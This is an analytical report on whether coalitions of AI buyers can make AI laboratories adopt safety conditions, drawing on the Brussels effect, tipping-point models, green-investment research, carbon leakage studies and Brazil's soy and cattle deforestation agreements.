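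The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU's borders. The form that matters for buyers occurs when companies follow the rules everywhere because that is easier than maintaining two standards. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Bradford demonstrates the effect for environmental standards, health and safety, data protection and several other fields. *Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy* lists Bradford's five conditions for it: a large market, targets that cannot easily move away, the capacity to regulate, strict standards, and non-divisibility, which means that a company cannot cheaply follow the rule in one place only.

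Siegmann and Anderljung apply the idea to AI and explain what makes it expensive to offer separate versions of a system. They use the word "fork" for the point where two versions diverge. An early fork changes something fundamental, such as the training data, so the company may have to train a second model. A late fork changes something superficial. Tesla, for example, met a European rule on driver assistance with a software update that limited Autopilot on European cars only.

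A laboratory can vary filters, notices to users and contract terms by customer after it has trained a model. OpenAI gave some outside testers a version of GPT-5 without safety filters, which suggests that running one model with different filters for different customers is not difficult. A coalition that asks for stronger filters will probably get them only for its own members.

A laboratory cannot meet a company-wide condition, such as protecting model weights, by making a separate version for coalition members. It could meet an outside testing condition that way if the condition covered only models sold to members, because it could then release an untested model to everyone else. The coalition therefore has to apply the testing condition to the whole company.

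Polsky and Doty are more optimistic. They argue that a group of public buyers can set a common standard because technology companies do not want to sell one AI system in California and a substantially different one in New York or Texas. This seems right for demands that would require a separate model, but much less so for the GovAI Coalition's own demands, which are mostly for documents and explanations. A vendor can supply those to some customers and not others at little cost.

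### The tipping point

Bushnell and colleagues note that a large enough jurisdiction can make it cheaper for an industry to build all its products to the local standard. Carmakers have often ended up meeting California's pollution limits nationwide, though in those cases national regulators eventually adopted equally strict rules.

Siegmann and Anderljung set out the comparison that a company has to make. A single version saves the cost of maintaining two. Against that, the company bears the running costs of compliance on all its sales, and may lose customers who prefer the unrestricted product. A simplified form of their inequality gives the tipping point. Let f be the cost of maintaining a second version, as a share of the margin on all sales. Let c be the share of margin on outside sales that the company would give up by selling outside buyers the compliant version. One version for everyone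 is cheaper when

f > c(1 − s), or s > 1 − f ÷ c

Suppose c is 10 per cent, revenue leakage is 50 per cent and the condition has no other costs. If a second version costs 2 per cent of margin, the laboratory has three options, and which one it prefers depends on the coalition's size:

| Coalition's share of sales | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | Refuse |
| 4% to 80% | Make a separate version for members |
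| Above 80% | Sell everyone the compliant version |

If a second version costs 8 per cent instead, the laboratory refuses any coalition below 16 per cent, makes a separate version for one between 16 and 20 per cent, and sells everyone the compliant version above that. A coalition of a quarter of the laboratory's customers would change the product for every customer here, but only for its own members in the first case.

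A laboratory-level condition removes the middle option of making a second version for coalition members only. With the same costs, the laboratory then complies for everyone once the coalition exceeds 17 per cent of sales, however cheap a second version would have been. But a coalition with 10 per cent of sales gets nothing from such a condition, although a narrower one could have got its members a better product.

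The European Union is an encouraging precedent as far as size goes. Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of the world AI market at no less than 15 per cent, citing estimates of around 20, and tentatively concluded in 2022 that companies would apply parts of the proposed AI Act outside Europe. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* argues that the Act would have less influence abroad.

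But a coalition with the same share would be in a weaker position than the Union, because its members can resign. Siegmann and Anderljung think that European customers could not easily move their use of AI out of the Union's reach, so a company has to comply or give up the whole market.

### Estimates from finance

Economists have studied the very similar question of how many investors must refuse to own shares in polluting companies before a polluter cleans up. Published answers range from about a fifth of the market to more than four fifths.

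Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, give the lower figure. In their model, with inputs they consider realistic, more than 20 per cent of investors must be green before any polluting company reforms. At the time, green investors held at most 10 per cent of funds. Green investors in the model shun polluters, so the remaining investors have to hold more of those companies' shares than they would like, and they accept the extra risk only at a lower share price. A polluter reforms if the rise in its share price would exceed the cost of reforming.

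Schirnhofer (2010), *The Effect of Tax financed Subsidies on Corporate Behaviour and Green Investment*, a University of Vienna thesis that Zechner supervised, gives the details. The threshold in the main example is 25 per cent. It rises to about 60 per cent if either reform costs twice as much or three quarters of companies, instead of half, are acceptable to green investors from the start. The second result resembles reshuffling, because when there are plenty of clean companies to own, green investors can avoid the few polluters without much affecting them.

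Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, are far more pessimistic. They estimate that green investors would need over 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect. At present, with less than 2 per cent, they raise a polluter's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors, by 0.44 of a basis point, or less than one two-hundredth of a percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in slides on the same work, give an approximate formula for the rise:

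market risk premium × polluters' share of the market × g ÷ (1 − g) × (1 − ρ²)

The risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares, is 6 per cent here. Polluters make up 27 per cent of the market, and green investors control a fraction g of wealth. The correlation ρ, which measures how closely the returns on clean and polluting shares move together, is 0.93 in recent data.

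The correlation between clean and polluting shares accounts for most of the disagreement. When the two move almost in step, an ordinary investor takes on hardly any extra risk by holding more of the polluters, so a tiny discount is enough to make him buy whatever green investors sell. The 2001 model assumes a correlation of only 0.5. Changing that to 0.93, and nothing else, raises the model's threshold from 25 to about 86 per cent. Under the newer formula, green investors must hold 82 per cent of wealth to raise polluters' cost of capital by one percentage point, but only 31 per cent if the formula uses the older model's correlation and polluters make up half of the market.

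The pessimistic estimate is the better one for shares because the figure of 0.93 comes from actual share prices. Berk and van Binsbergen's findings also support it. They found that when a company joined an index of socially responsible American companies, its share price rose by about 0.25 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Such evidence should be read with caution, however. *Stochastic Social Preferences* (Dangl, Halling and colleagues, 2025) models companies that adjust their investments as investors' tastes change. In the model, a small change in tastes can have a large effect on what companies do while barely affecting the cost of capital, because the companies' response keeps prices from moving far. Likewise, a laboratory that accepted a coalition's conditions at once would lose no sales, so its accounts would not show that the coalition had influenced it.

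For AI buyers, the correlation corresponds to how readily outside customers buy what members stop buying. If those customers need almost no inducement, leakage is close to 100 per cent and the threshold is out of reach, as it seems to be for shares. But buyers have a large advantage over investors, because a customer who leaves takes revenue away directly and the laboratory has to find more. When an investor sells shares, another investor buys them and the company's cash flow doesn't change. So 80 per cent is too pessimistic as a general estimate for buyers, though perhaps not when laboratories have long queues of customers.

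### Promising to buy

Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that investors who want to do good fund projects that would otherwise lose money. Refusing to fund profitable ones achieves little, because plenty of other investors will fund them. A coalition could similarly offer long contracts, with a minimum annual spend, to laboratories that meet its conditions.

Bushnell and colleagues suggest that subsidies cause less leakage than rules that impose costs on firms, because subsidies don't give firms a reason to move their business elsewhere. They conclude that subsidies for particular clean technologies may be among the few climate policies that work for a small jurisdiction acting alone, even though economists usually consider them wasteful on a larger scale.

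A promise to go on buying what members already buy would add nothing, however. A laboratory that turned it down would lose the same sales as under a boycott, and replace them in the same way. The offer has to include something new, such as a higher price. If the extra payment is worth b, as a share of the laboratory's margin on all sales, complying pays when

b + s(1 − L) > k + d(1 − s)

Suppose the coalition accounts for 20 per cent of sales, k and d are 5 per cent, and leakage is 100 per cent. A boycott would be useless, but an extra payment worth 9 per cent of the laboratory's total margin would be enough. If the laboratory's margin is 60 cents on the dollar, members would have to pay 27 per cent more for their purchases. That is a lot to ask of a purchasing department, particularly when competitors outside the coalition get the same tested model at the ordinary price.

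Long contracts may be a cheaper way to persuade a laboratory, because a guaranteed minimum spend makes ordering computing capacity in advance less risky. The guarantee is worth little while customers are waiting for capacity, but considerably more when the laboratory is deciding whether to commit to another data centre. The coalition's members take on the risk instead, since they may be tied to a model that has fallen behind its rivals.

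Promises to buy can also reshuffle purchases without changing production. Bushnell and colleagues describe a Californian rule that favours ethanol made by low-carbon methods. If enough clean ethanol already exists, California buys it, other states buy the dirty ethanol that Californians used to buy, and farmers change nothing. Similarly, a coalition that signs a contract with a laboratory that already meets its conditions may be paying for what the laboratory would have done anyway. If the coalition reserves the money for laboratories that do not yet comply, it rewards them for waiting. Offering the contract to all laboratories, on conditions that none yet meets, avoids both problems but brings back the higher cost of strict conditions.

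Bushnell and colleagues raise other objections to subsidies that also apply to AI. Choosing the right technology to support takes knowledge that officials often lack, and a coalition might similarly pay for tests that reveal little. Subsidies are hard to withdraw once someone depends on them. They can also increase use of a product that is still harmful, though less so than the alternative. This last objection is more serious for AI than for fuel, because laboratories spend much of what they earn on training the next model. A generous contract could pay for better testing but also speed up development of the systems that most need testing.

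A long contract also reduces the coalition's bargaining power once it is signed. Members who have committed to three years of spending cannot threaten to leave in the second year if the laboratory cuts testers' access. The contract would need to release them from the minimum spend if the laboratory breaks the conditions, and to name an outside body to decide whether it has.

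## Climate-policy models and statistics: measured leakage rates

The threshold share depends heavily on leakage, which nobody has yet measured for AI buyers. Climate economists have measured it for carbon in two ways. Before a policy starts, they build a model of the world economy, add a carbon price in some countries and calculate how much more the others emit. Once a policy has run for some years, they compare the companies or countries it covers with similar ones it does not cover.

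Simulations isolate the policy's effect, but their leakage estimates depend on the elasticities that modellers assume. Statistical studies use data from real events, which recessions and fuel prices also affect, and the data usually cover only one of the routes by which emissions leak.

### Simulated rates and the size of the coalition

In *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) reviewed 64 simulation and statistical studies of schemes in which a government issues a limited number of permits to emit and lets companies trade them. In the 25 simulation studies that gave comparable figures, leakage averaged 27 per cent and ranged from −8 to 90 per cent. A negative rate means emissions outside the scheme also fell, for example because cleaner technology spread.

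They then compared the 217 estimates in those 25 studies and found that the leakage rate is about 4.7 points lower when a scheme covers 10 percentage points more of the world's emissions. This is the closest available measure of how a coalition's size affects leakage. It roughly agrees with the supply-and-demand formula, which implies a fall of about 3 points for each 10 points of market share when both elasticities are 1.

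A coalition that grew from 10 to 30 per cent of the market might therefore expect leakage to fall by 6 to 9 points. Even a fall of this size matters when leakage is high. If revenue leakage fell from 80 to 71 per cent, the threshold share would drop from 40 to 29 per cent, with k and d both at 5 per cent as before.

There are reasons not to rely on the 4.7 figure. Differences between studies account for nearly half of the variation in the estimates, and models of the whole economy give rates 17 points lower than other models do. *Fossil Fuel Supply, Leakage and the Effectiveness of Border Measures* (Boeters and Bollen, 2012) shows that in most whole-economy models, the leakage from each further cut rises sharply when a large coalition sets ambitious targets, because the standard way of modelling fuel supply makes producers less responsive as demand shrinks. Leakage rates are more stable when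 the models use a constant supply elasticity.

The European Parliament's *Economic assessment of Carbon Leakage and Carbon Border Adjustment* (2020) reports that models of single industries such as cement and steel often give leakage rates of up to 100 per cent. These models usually treat foreign and domestic steel as identical, so customers switch easily. The briefing dismisses Babiker's rate of 130 per cent because it holds only in special circumstances, such as when a few firms dominate and large producers have much lower unit costs. Those circumstances are unusual for the world economy but describe AI laboratories fairly well. However, AI models are not identical products, which should reduce leakage.

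### Two routes that respond differently

Böhringer and Rosendahl show that the two routes of leakage, the movement of production and the price of fuel, reinforce each other. They also show that when fuel supply is more elastic or fuel demand less elastic, less leaks through the fuel price, as the supply-and-demand formula implies, but more leaks through the movement of production. In their simulations of European Union climate policy, the fuel price is the larger route unless the supply elasticity is quite high and the demand elasticity quite low.

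This is discouraging for AI buyers, because a coalition that withdraws demand acts through the counterpart of the fuel price. But the opposite responses also have a rough parallel in AI. The fixed computing capacity that makes leakage high in the short run also makes a laboratory that accepts the conditions less likely to lose outside customers to its rivals, because they have no room for them. In the threshold model, L is therefore high but d is low. The low d only partly offsets the high L. With leakage of 90 per cent, lowering d from 5 per cent to zero reduces the threshold from 67 to 50 per cent.

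### What happened after policies began

Statistical studies have mostly found less leakage than the simulations predict. When Chen and colleagues pooled the more reliable studies, they found no statistically significant effect on international trade or on emissions that companies shift between their own sites. In Tokyo and Saitama, companies even cut emissions at sites that the schemes did not cover.

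Investment was the exception, because companies subject to carbon trading put more money into places without it. In China's pilot schemes this shift appeared within about three years, although permits cost only around $5 a tonne. An AI laboratory might similarly plan a data centre for a foreign government long before any change of customers appeared in its sales figures.

The figures for trade are low partly because the policies cost too little to give companies much reason to move production. The European Parliament briefing cites a finding that emission costs under the European scheme were less than 0.65 per cent of material costs in 95 per cent of manufacturing sectors. Most sectors made a net gain once their free permits were counted.

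Misch and Wingender (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, avoided this problem by studying energy prices, which have varied far more than carbon prices. Their data cover 21 sectors in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015. They controlled for anything that affected a whole country or a whole sector in a given year, so most of the remaining price variation came from taxes and from differences in the fuels each sector uses. They then estimated how a sector's energy price affects its emissions and the carbon emitted in making its exports and imports.

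A 1 per cent rise in the energy price cut domestic emissions by 0.52 per cent and the carbon in exports by 0.32 per cent. The carbon in imports hardly changed. To turn these results into a leakage rate, Misch and Wingender assumed that foreign consumption stays the same, so that other countries make whatever the home country stops exporting:

leakage rate = (fall in carbon exported + rise in carbon imported) ÷ cut in domestic emissions

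In the United States, a 1 per cent price rise moves about 1 million tonnes of emissions abroad and cuts 14.5 million at home, a leakage rate of 7 per cent. The average across all 38 countries is 25 per cent. This probably understates total leakage, because the method leaves out leakage through fuel prices.

In their country figures, leakage is also lower when neighbours act together. Britain and the 14 older members of the European Union have an average leakage rate of 28 per cent when each acts alone, but a rate of 15 per cent as a single bloc, because the policy then still covers production that moves from France to Germany. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation with a similar result, in which leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28 to 3 per cent if China joins the European Union's efforts. This suggests that a coalition of AI buyers should recruit the firms most likely to take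 over its members' capacity, even if other firms would be easier to persuade.

An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, gives lower estimates for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries. The median leakage rate is about 3 per cent, but the average is 14 per cent because a minority of cases, such as basic metals and small open economies, leak much more. Carbon taxes and permit trading increased the volume of imports and their carbon intensity, whereas support for clean technology tended to make imports cleaner. This fits the earlier argument that a promise to buy may leak less than a boycott.

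### California's rules for electricity buyers

California's climate policy is the closest climate parallel to a buyers' coalition because it regulates companies that bring electricity into the state, while most climate policies regulate producers.

A 2006 state law required California's emissions to return to their 1990 level by 2020. Imports supplied about a third of the state's electricity but accounted for half of the emissions from its power supply. California had no authority over power plants in other states, so it regulated whoever first delivered the power to its grid. An importer had to hold permits for the emissions of the plant that generated the electricity.

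The western states already had plenty of clean power. Bushnell and colleagues projected that California would need 340 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020. Carbon-free sources in the West, mainly large dams and nuclear plants, had produced 265 terawatt-hours in 2004. If suppliers assigned all of that to California, generating the other 75 terawatt-hours would emit only 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, far below the 1990 level of 80 million. Suppliers could sell customers in other states the coal power that California used to buy, and no plant would have to run differently.

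Bushnell and colleagues offered this as an illustration, not a forecast, since it assumes every supplier is free to trade. Even after allowing for several likely obstacles, they concluded that California was too small a part of the western market for such a policy to change much by itself. Reshuffling is also unusually easy with electricity because nobody can trace a unit of power back to a particular plant, so suppliers only need to rewrite contracts.

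Importers could also get around the rule through what Bushnell, Chen and Zaragoza-Watkins (2013), in *Downstream regulation of CO2 emissions in California's electricity sector*, call laundering. When an importer could not show where its power came from, the state assumed a fairly clean gas plant had generated it. The owner of coal power could therefore sell it to a trader, buy back the same amount without a stated origin, and report less than half of coal's usual emissions. If importers had done this with all the coal power that California knowingly imported in 2009, reported emissions would have fallen by about 10 million tonnes with no change in actual emissions.

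The state responded by banning reshuffling. It required an official at each company to swear, under penalty of perjury, that the company had not used any scheme to claim reductions that were not real. But the state did not define reshuffling, and a federal energy commissioner warned that the uncertainty was alarming companies that sold power to California. The state suspended enforcement for at least 18 months and later listed 13 business practices that did not count as reshuffling. *Leakage in California's Carbon Market* (Cullenward, 2014) describes the result as a flat prohibition followed by exemptions for a broad series of activities.

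Leakage would have depended on how well the ban on reshuffling worked. Using a model of the whole economy, Caron, Rausch and Winchester (2015) estimated in *Leakage from Sub-national Climate Initiatives* that leakage would be 45 per cent if California ignored imported power, but only 9 per cent if it counted imports and the ban held. In the 2013 simulation, without strict barriers to changing suppliers, regulating importers worked only marginally better than regulating power plants inside the state.

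Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, simulated the rules as the state applied them. In the simulation, leakage in the electricity sector was 96 per cent in 2013 and 83 per cent in 2016. They also checked these figures against what happened, by comparing western coal and gas plants with plants elsewhere in the country that had run at similar levels before the policy. The statistical estimates were consistent with some reshuffling but very imprecise, ranging from 41 to 218 per cent in 2013 and from 17 to 177 per cent in 2016. Leakage was therefore probably substantial, but it is unclear whether it cancelled a fifth of the benefit or all of it.

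Ten north-eastern and mid-Atlantic states chose to regulate power plants instead. Bushnell and colleagues report official projections that for every 100 tonnes cut at plants in those states, 18 to 27 tonnes would move to plants in unregulated states. A later statistical study by Fell and Maniloff, cited by Lo Prete and colleagues, put the rate at about 50 per cent. Total emissions still fell, because coal plants inside the region ran less and cleaner gas plants outside ran more. California's buyers could meet their targets with new paperwork, but when a policy regulates producers, emissions can leak only if some other plant generates more, and transmission capacity limits how much power that plant can send.

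A buyers' coalition can learn from California's mistake about electricity of unknown origin. Many firms buy AI inside other software and may not know which laboratory's model the software uses. If the coalition treated unidentified models as acceptable, members could satisfy the conditions by not asking which model they were using. It would do better to assume that an unidentified model fails the conditions.

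### Measures against leakage

Governments have two main ways to reduce leakage. With a border carbon adjustment, importers pay for the carbon emitted in making their goods, and exporters may get a refund of their carbon costs. With output-based allocation, companies receive free permits in proportion to their output, so they still gain by emitting less per tonne of product but have less reason to cut production.

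Chen and colleagues find that such measures are associated with leakage rates about 9 percentage points lower. They estimate that border adjustments alone reduce leakage by about 8 points and output-based allocation by 6.5 points, though the latter figure rests on few estimates and is not statistically significant. An earlier survey, summarised in the European Parliament briefing, found that border adjustments reduced average leakage from 14 to 6 per cent.

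Neither measure does much about the fuel price. Böhringer and Rosendahl find that both work better when fuel supply responds strongly to price and demand responds weakly, which is also when less leakage occurs through fuel prices. Montrone, Wehrl and Scholz (2026) explain that the European Union's border mechanism also does nothing for European exporters, who are losing their free permits, although it evens out carbon costs between European and imported goods. Böhringer, Dube and colleagues report in *Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited* that critics also suspect border adjustments are meant to protect domestic industry.

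A private coalition cannot tax anyone, but it could do something similar to a border adjustment by applying its conditions to its suppliers. For example, a hospital group could require the firms that handle its billing and medical records to use only AI from laboratories that meet the conditions. This would bring in outside buyers that want the members' business, but not a defence ministry or a consumer, much as a border charge does not stop other countries from burning cheap oil.

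The counterpart of output-based allocation would be to pay a compliant laboratory for each unit it sells to anyone. The laboratory could then keep its prices low and retain its outside customers, which would reduce d, the outside sales lost by complying. It would also be expensive, because the coalition would be subsidising its members' competitors.

Whether a coalition can penalise outsiders affects its membership as well as leakage. The European Parliament briefing cites William Nordhaus's argument that, without penalties on countries that stay out, only climate coalitions that do very little are stable, whereas small trade penalties could sustain a large and ambitious one. An AI coalition could exclude outsiders from its members' contracts, but this is a weak penalty for any firm that does not sell to those members.

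### Applying the rates to AI

If the average simulated rate of 27 per cent applied to AI, the threshold would be a favourable 13 per cent of a laboratory's sales, with k and d at 5 per cent. But the full range of simulated rates gives thresholds from 9 to 67 per cent, which rules out very little. These rates also measure leakage in tonnes of carbon, while a laboratory cares about revenue.

More fundamentally, a carbon price imposes a small cost on each of many producers, which adjust their output a little, while a coalition threatens a few named companies with losing a lot of business and offers to stay if they comply. If a laboratory agrees, members have no reason to leave, so there is no withdrawn demand for others to take up. Leakage rates can help predict what a laboratory would lose by refusing, but they do not measure how likely it is to refuse.

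Leakage rates measured under mild policies may also be a poor guide to leakage when losses are large. The European Parliament briefing points out that when moving production has a fixed cost, the incentive to move grows more than proportionally with the strictness of the policy. Entering a new market has fixed costs too. A laboratory that lost 2 per cent of its revenue might not build the secure facilities needed for secret military work to replace it, but one that lost 20 per cent might. This effect runs counter to the finding that larger coalitions leak less.

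California's experience applies more directly, because AI, like electricity, is easy for a seller to reassign from one buyer to another. A data centre can switch from serving a bank to serving a retailer within a day, without shipping anything. But reshuffling in California also depended on a large existing supply of clean power. The Californian rates of 83 and 96 per cent are therefore a better warning than the 27 per cent average only if a big laboratory already meets the coalition's condition.

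## Buyer agreements and embargoes in commodity markets

California's rules left most power plants running as before because suppliers could assign existing clean electricity to Californian customers. Buyers of soy, cattle, oil and eggs have also set conditions on producers or refused to buy from them. These buyers made between about half and nine tenths of purchases in their markets, so the four cases give some idea of when producers change their methods rather than just finding other customers.

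### Soy from the Amazon

In May 2006 a Greenpeace report linked the American grain traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM to the clearing of millions of hectares of rainforest. By July, two Brazilian trade associations had announced that their members would not buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. Those members handled 90 per cent of the trade in Amazon soy (Heilmayr 2020, *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*). The traders first agreed to a two-year ban, renewed it repeatedly, and made it indefinite in 2016. They also moved the cut-off date from July 2006 to July 2008, which allowed soy from land cleared between those dates.

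A working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies enforced the moratorium. Each year it mapped soy fields, compared them with the government's satellite records of deforestation and listed the farms in violation. Traders had to check this list before buying. The group found violations on only 1.4 per cent of the Amazon land planted with soy.

High compliance does not prove that the moratorium saved any forest, because deforestation was already falling when it began. Between 2004 and 2012 the annual rate in the Brazilian Amazon dropped by 84 per cent, and several government policies contributed. Heilmayr separated out the moratorium's effect with three comparisons at once: before and after 2006, inside the Amazon and in the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, and on land suitable or unsuitable for soy. The moratorium applied only to soy and only in the Amazon, so its effect should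 appear as

(change on suitable land in the Amazon − change on suitable land in the Cerrado) − (the same difference for unsuitable land)

The last term removes anything that affected the whole Amazon, such as stricter policing, and the middle term anything that affected soy land everywhere, such as a fall in crop prices. The remaining effect was a reduction of 0.66 percentage points a year in the share of suitable forest cleared, with a margin of error of 0.32. That is about 35 per cent less clearing than would otherwise have happened, or 18,000 square kilometres of forest over ten years, plus or minus 9,000. The moratorium accounted for about a quarter of the total fall in clearing on such land.

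Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, report that nearly a third of soy expansion in the Amazon directly replaced forest when the moratorium began, and that this share then fell to almost nothing. The area under soy still more than tripled, because farmers could plant on 10 to 15 million hectares of land cleared before 2008. Farmers did not need new customers. They changed where they planted and sold more soy to the same traders, which is the result an AI coalition would hope for.

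Rausch and colleagues compared markets under the moratorium with nearby markets and found no systematic difference in the prices that farmers received. In the threshold model's terms, the cost of complying was low because farmers could plant on plentiful old pasture. Revenue leakage was probably low too, since traders outside the agreement handled only a tenth of the crop. An AI laboratory that has to delay a release has no comparable alternative to old pasture.

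Even with the support of 90 per cent of the trade, the moratorium worked only where traders could tell which farms had broken the rules. Heilmayr looked separately at places in the states of Mato Grosso and Pará that the working group monitored and at farms whose boundaries were recorded in a public land registry. The moratorium had no detectable effect on land that was neither monitored nor registered, but where land was both, annual clearing fell by 1.53 percentage points, more than twice the average reduction.

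### How much clearing moved elsewhere

Heilmayr also looked for leakage where it seemed most likely. Clearing on Cerrado land near the Amazon's edge did not increase relative to land further away. Nor did clearing shift to unmonitored parts of the Amazon, and soy farmers did not clear more forest for other purposes. But these tests compare one place with another, so they would miss displacement spread thinly over a large area, and Heilmayr makes no claim about deforestation worldwide.

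A simulation can pick up displacement of that kind. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, used a model of world trade and land use for the years 2011 to 2016. They assumed that farmers could not clear forest in any municipality where committed traders held at least 75 per cent of the market, and let prices and production adjust everywhere else. The results, in hectares, were:

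| | Hectares |
|---|---|
| Clearing avoided where the moratorium applied | 409,000 |
| Extra clearing elsewhere in the Amazon | 104,000 |
| Extra clearing in the Cerrado | 67,000 |
| Extra clearing in the rest of Brazil | 44,000 |
| Extra clearing abroad | 13,000 |
| Net saving | about 180,000 |

Leakage within Brazil was therefore 53 per cent. That is high for a group of buyers with nine tenths of a market. Villoria and colleagues attribute it to the fact that only 10 per cent of Brazil's forest lay in municipalities where committed traders passed the 75 per cent mark, so farmers had plenty of other forest to clear. When the simulation extended the rules to every company that exports to the European Union, the protected share of forest rose to 15 per cent and leakage fell to 43 per cent. Similarly, a coalition of AI buyers that included nearly every hospital would still be small, because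 hospitals are a small part of a laboratory's potential market.

Leakage abroad was only about 3 per cent because American farmers replaced most of the lost Brazilian production with soy grown on existing farmland. The replacement soy therefore did much less harm per tonne than the soy it replaced. This had little to do with the coalition, and Villoria and colleagues warn that the result would be different for palm oil, because oil palm grows mainly where there is tropical forest.

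The statistical and simulated results are compatible. The statistical results are firmer evidence that farmers in the Amazon changed their behavior, while the simulated results depend on assumptions about how land use responds to prices. Together, they suggest that the moratorium saved a good deal of forest in the Amazon, but that the net saving worldwide was perhaps half as large.

### How the moratorium ended

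The moratorium broke down because state governments made membership expensive, not because of indifferent buyers. Soy producers had long complained that the traders' rule was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear a fifth of their property. In 2024 Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state, passed a law restricting tax incentives for companies that took part. Reuters' *Brazil's Supreme Court deals blow to Amazon 'Soy Moratorium'* (2025) reported in April that the Supreme Court would let the state go ahead with the law.

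The traders were also accused of running a cartel, and in August 2025 the competition authority, CADE, suspended the moratorium while it investigated. Mongabay's *Brazilian court restores Amazon soy moratorium for now* (2025) reports that a federal judge lifted the suspension about a week later, reasoning that an inquiry could take years. The tax law took effect on 1 January 2026. Within days, Bunge, Cargill and the Brazilian trader Amaggi were giving up their commitment, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). Most of the other traders also left early that year.

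On 12 August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the soy moratorium was constitutional, but that states could keep penalising companies for joining such agreements. Justice Flávio Dino, whose opinion prevailed, reasoned that companies may buy soy from whomever they like and that a state may likewise decide whom to subsidise (Macia, *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições com “ideia de equilíbrio”*, 2026). Three justices would have left the moratorium's validity to the competition authority, which closed its cartel inquiry later that month (MLex, *Brazil’s CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). The ruling probably came too late, since the main traders' association now refers to the moratorium in the past tense (Sa Pessoa, *Contradictions found in Brazil’s goal to slow soy production, Amazon deforestation*).

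Rausch and colleagues project that the end of the soy moratorium will lead to 1.4 million hectares of additional clearing over ten years, with a margin of error of about half that figure. A market analyst quoted by DW expects soy to spread by 150,000 hectares in Mato Grosso without a dramatic jump in deforestation, but it is too early to check either forecast.

The threshold model has no term for a government that charges buyers for belonging to a coalition. In Brazil, such a charge broke up the moratorium in a few weeks, after it had survived nineteen years of competition from other traders. Having few members made the moratorium easy to organise in 2006, but it also made it easy to dissolve once a handful of companies considered the tax they would owe. AI buyers who agree on whom to avoid could also be accused of forming a cartel, as the moratorium's members were, and a Brazilian ruling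 would not protect them in other countries.

Most of the departing traders still have their own public commitments on deforestation. Rausch and colleagues fear that these will produce parallel supply chains, in which farms without recent clearing supply the committed companies and all other soy goes to less demanding ones. They want any successor agreement to judge the whole farm, so that a farmer cannot sell crops from old fields to one buyer and crops from new fields to another. Applying a condition to a whole AI laboratory instead of one version of its product has the same purpose.

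### Cattle from the Amazon

Cattle ranching accounts for over 70 per cent of deforestation in the Amazon, so an effective agreement on cattle could save far more forest. In 2009, again under pressure from Greenpeace, the four largest meatpackers signed what became known as the G4 agreement, promising to stop buying from ranches with new clearing. That year federal prosecutors in Pará created a similar agreement for slaughterhouses with a record of buying from illegally cleared land, and other states later adopted it.

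*Can companies end deforestation* (Levy, 2022) estimates, from the permits that accompany cattle to slaughter, that companies that had signed either agreement bought 66 per cent of the cattle slaughtered in the Amazon's three main cattle states between 2010 and 2018. But many companies in the prosecutors' scheme had no system for monitoring ranches. The stricter G4 companies had only 26 per cent of the market in Pará, the state with the most deforestation, according to the published version of the research, as quoted by Re Soil Foundation (2023).

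The gaps in the agreements' coverage were mostly in Brazil's domestic market. The agreements applied to 82 per cent of the beef exported from the Brazilian Amazon, but Brazilians accounted for 81 per cent of demand between 2015 and 2017. Ranchers whom the exporters turned away could sell to slaughterhouses that supplied local butchers.

*Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage* (Alix-Garcia and Gibbs, 2017) gave the first careful estimate of how the agreements affected forests. It relied on the agreements reaching different areas at different times, partly because the signatories were buying other companies' slaughterhouses. It found that by the end of 2014, forest cover around the signatories' plants was on average no higher than it would have been without the agreements.

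That average combined two opposite effects. On ranches that had joined the public land registry early, the agreements prevented about 6 per cent of deforestation. On ranches that registered later, forest loss rose by enough to cancel the gain. Meatpackers could check a registered ranch by comparing its boundaries with satellite images, so clearing had apparently moved to land they could not yet check.

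Ranchers could also keep supplying the signatories indirectly. Cattle often pass through several farms before slaughter, and the meatpackers checked only the last one, so a rancher with newly cleared land could sell animals to a neighbour with a clean record, who then sold them to the meatpackers. Levy traced suppliers farm by farm in Pará and found that ranchers who sold directly to committed companies and then cleared forest were significantly more likely than others to switch to selling through an intermediary. Coalition members could similarly end up using AI that doesn't meet their conditions if it is built into other companies' software.

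Levy nonetheless concluded that this laundering mattered less than the many slaughterhouses that had made no commitment, because ranchers could sell to them without disguising where the cattle came from. Rausch, Christie and colleagues matched maps of 94,000 properties in Mato Grosso and Pará with records of cattle movements, and linked 88 per cent of the properties to slaughterhouses under an agreement. Most of those ranches would come under the rules if the signatory meatpackers checked their whole supply chain.

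Levy's own estimate is more favourable than the earlier one. It compares municipalities over time as the G4 companies' share of the local cattle market changed, allowing for cattle prices, fines, protected areas and other influences. Between 2010 and 2018, the G4 agreement reduced deforestation by 15 per cent (±8 points), which saved about 7,000 square kilometres of forest. If every company had adopted an equally effective commitment, the reduction would have been 50 per cent (±28 points).

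The two studies cover different periods, and Levy measures only the stricter agreement, so both may be right. But neither identifies a tipping point. Levy's equation assumes that deforestation falls smoothly as the market share of committed companies rises, so it would produce a smooth line even if deforestation actually dropped suddenly at a particular share.

Some leakage may also have crossed from one product to another. In a preliminary paper, Moffette and Gibbs find that the cattle agreements pushed ranching into areas where soy had previously expanded, and that competition for land there grew and deforestation increased. Studies of a single agreement would capture only part of this effect.

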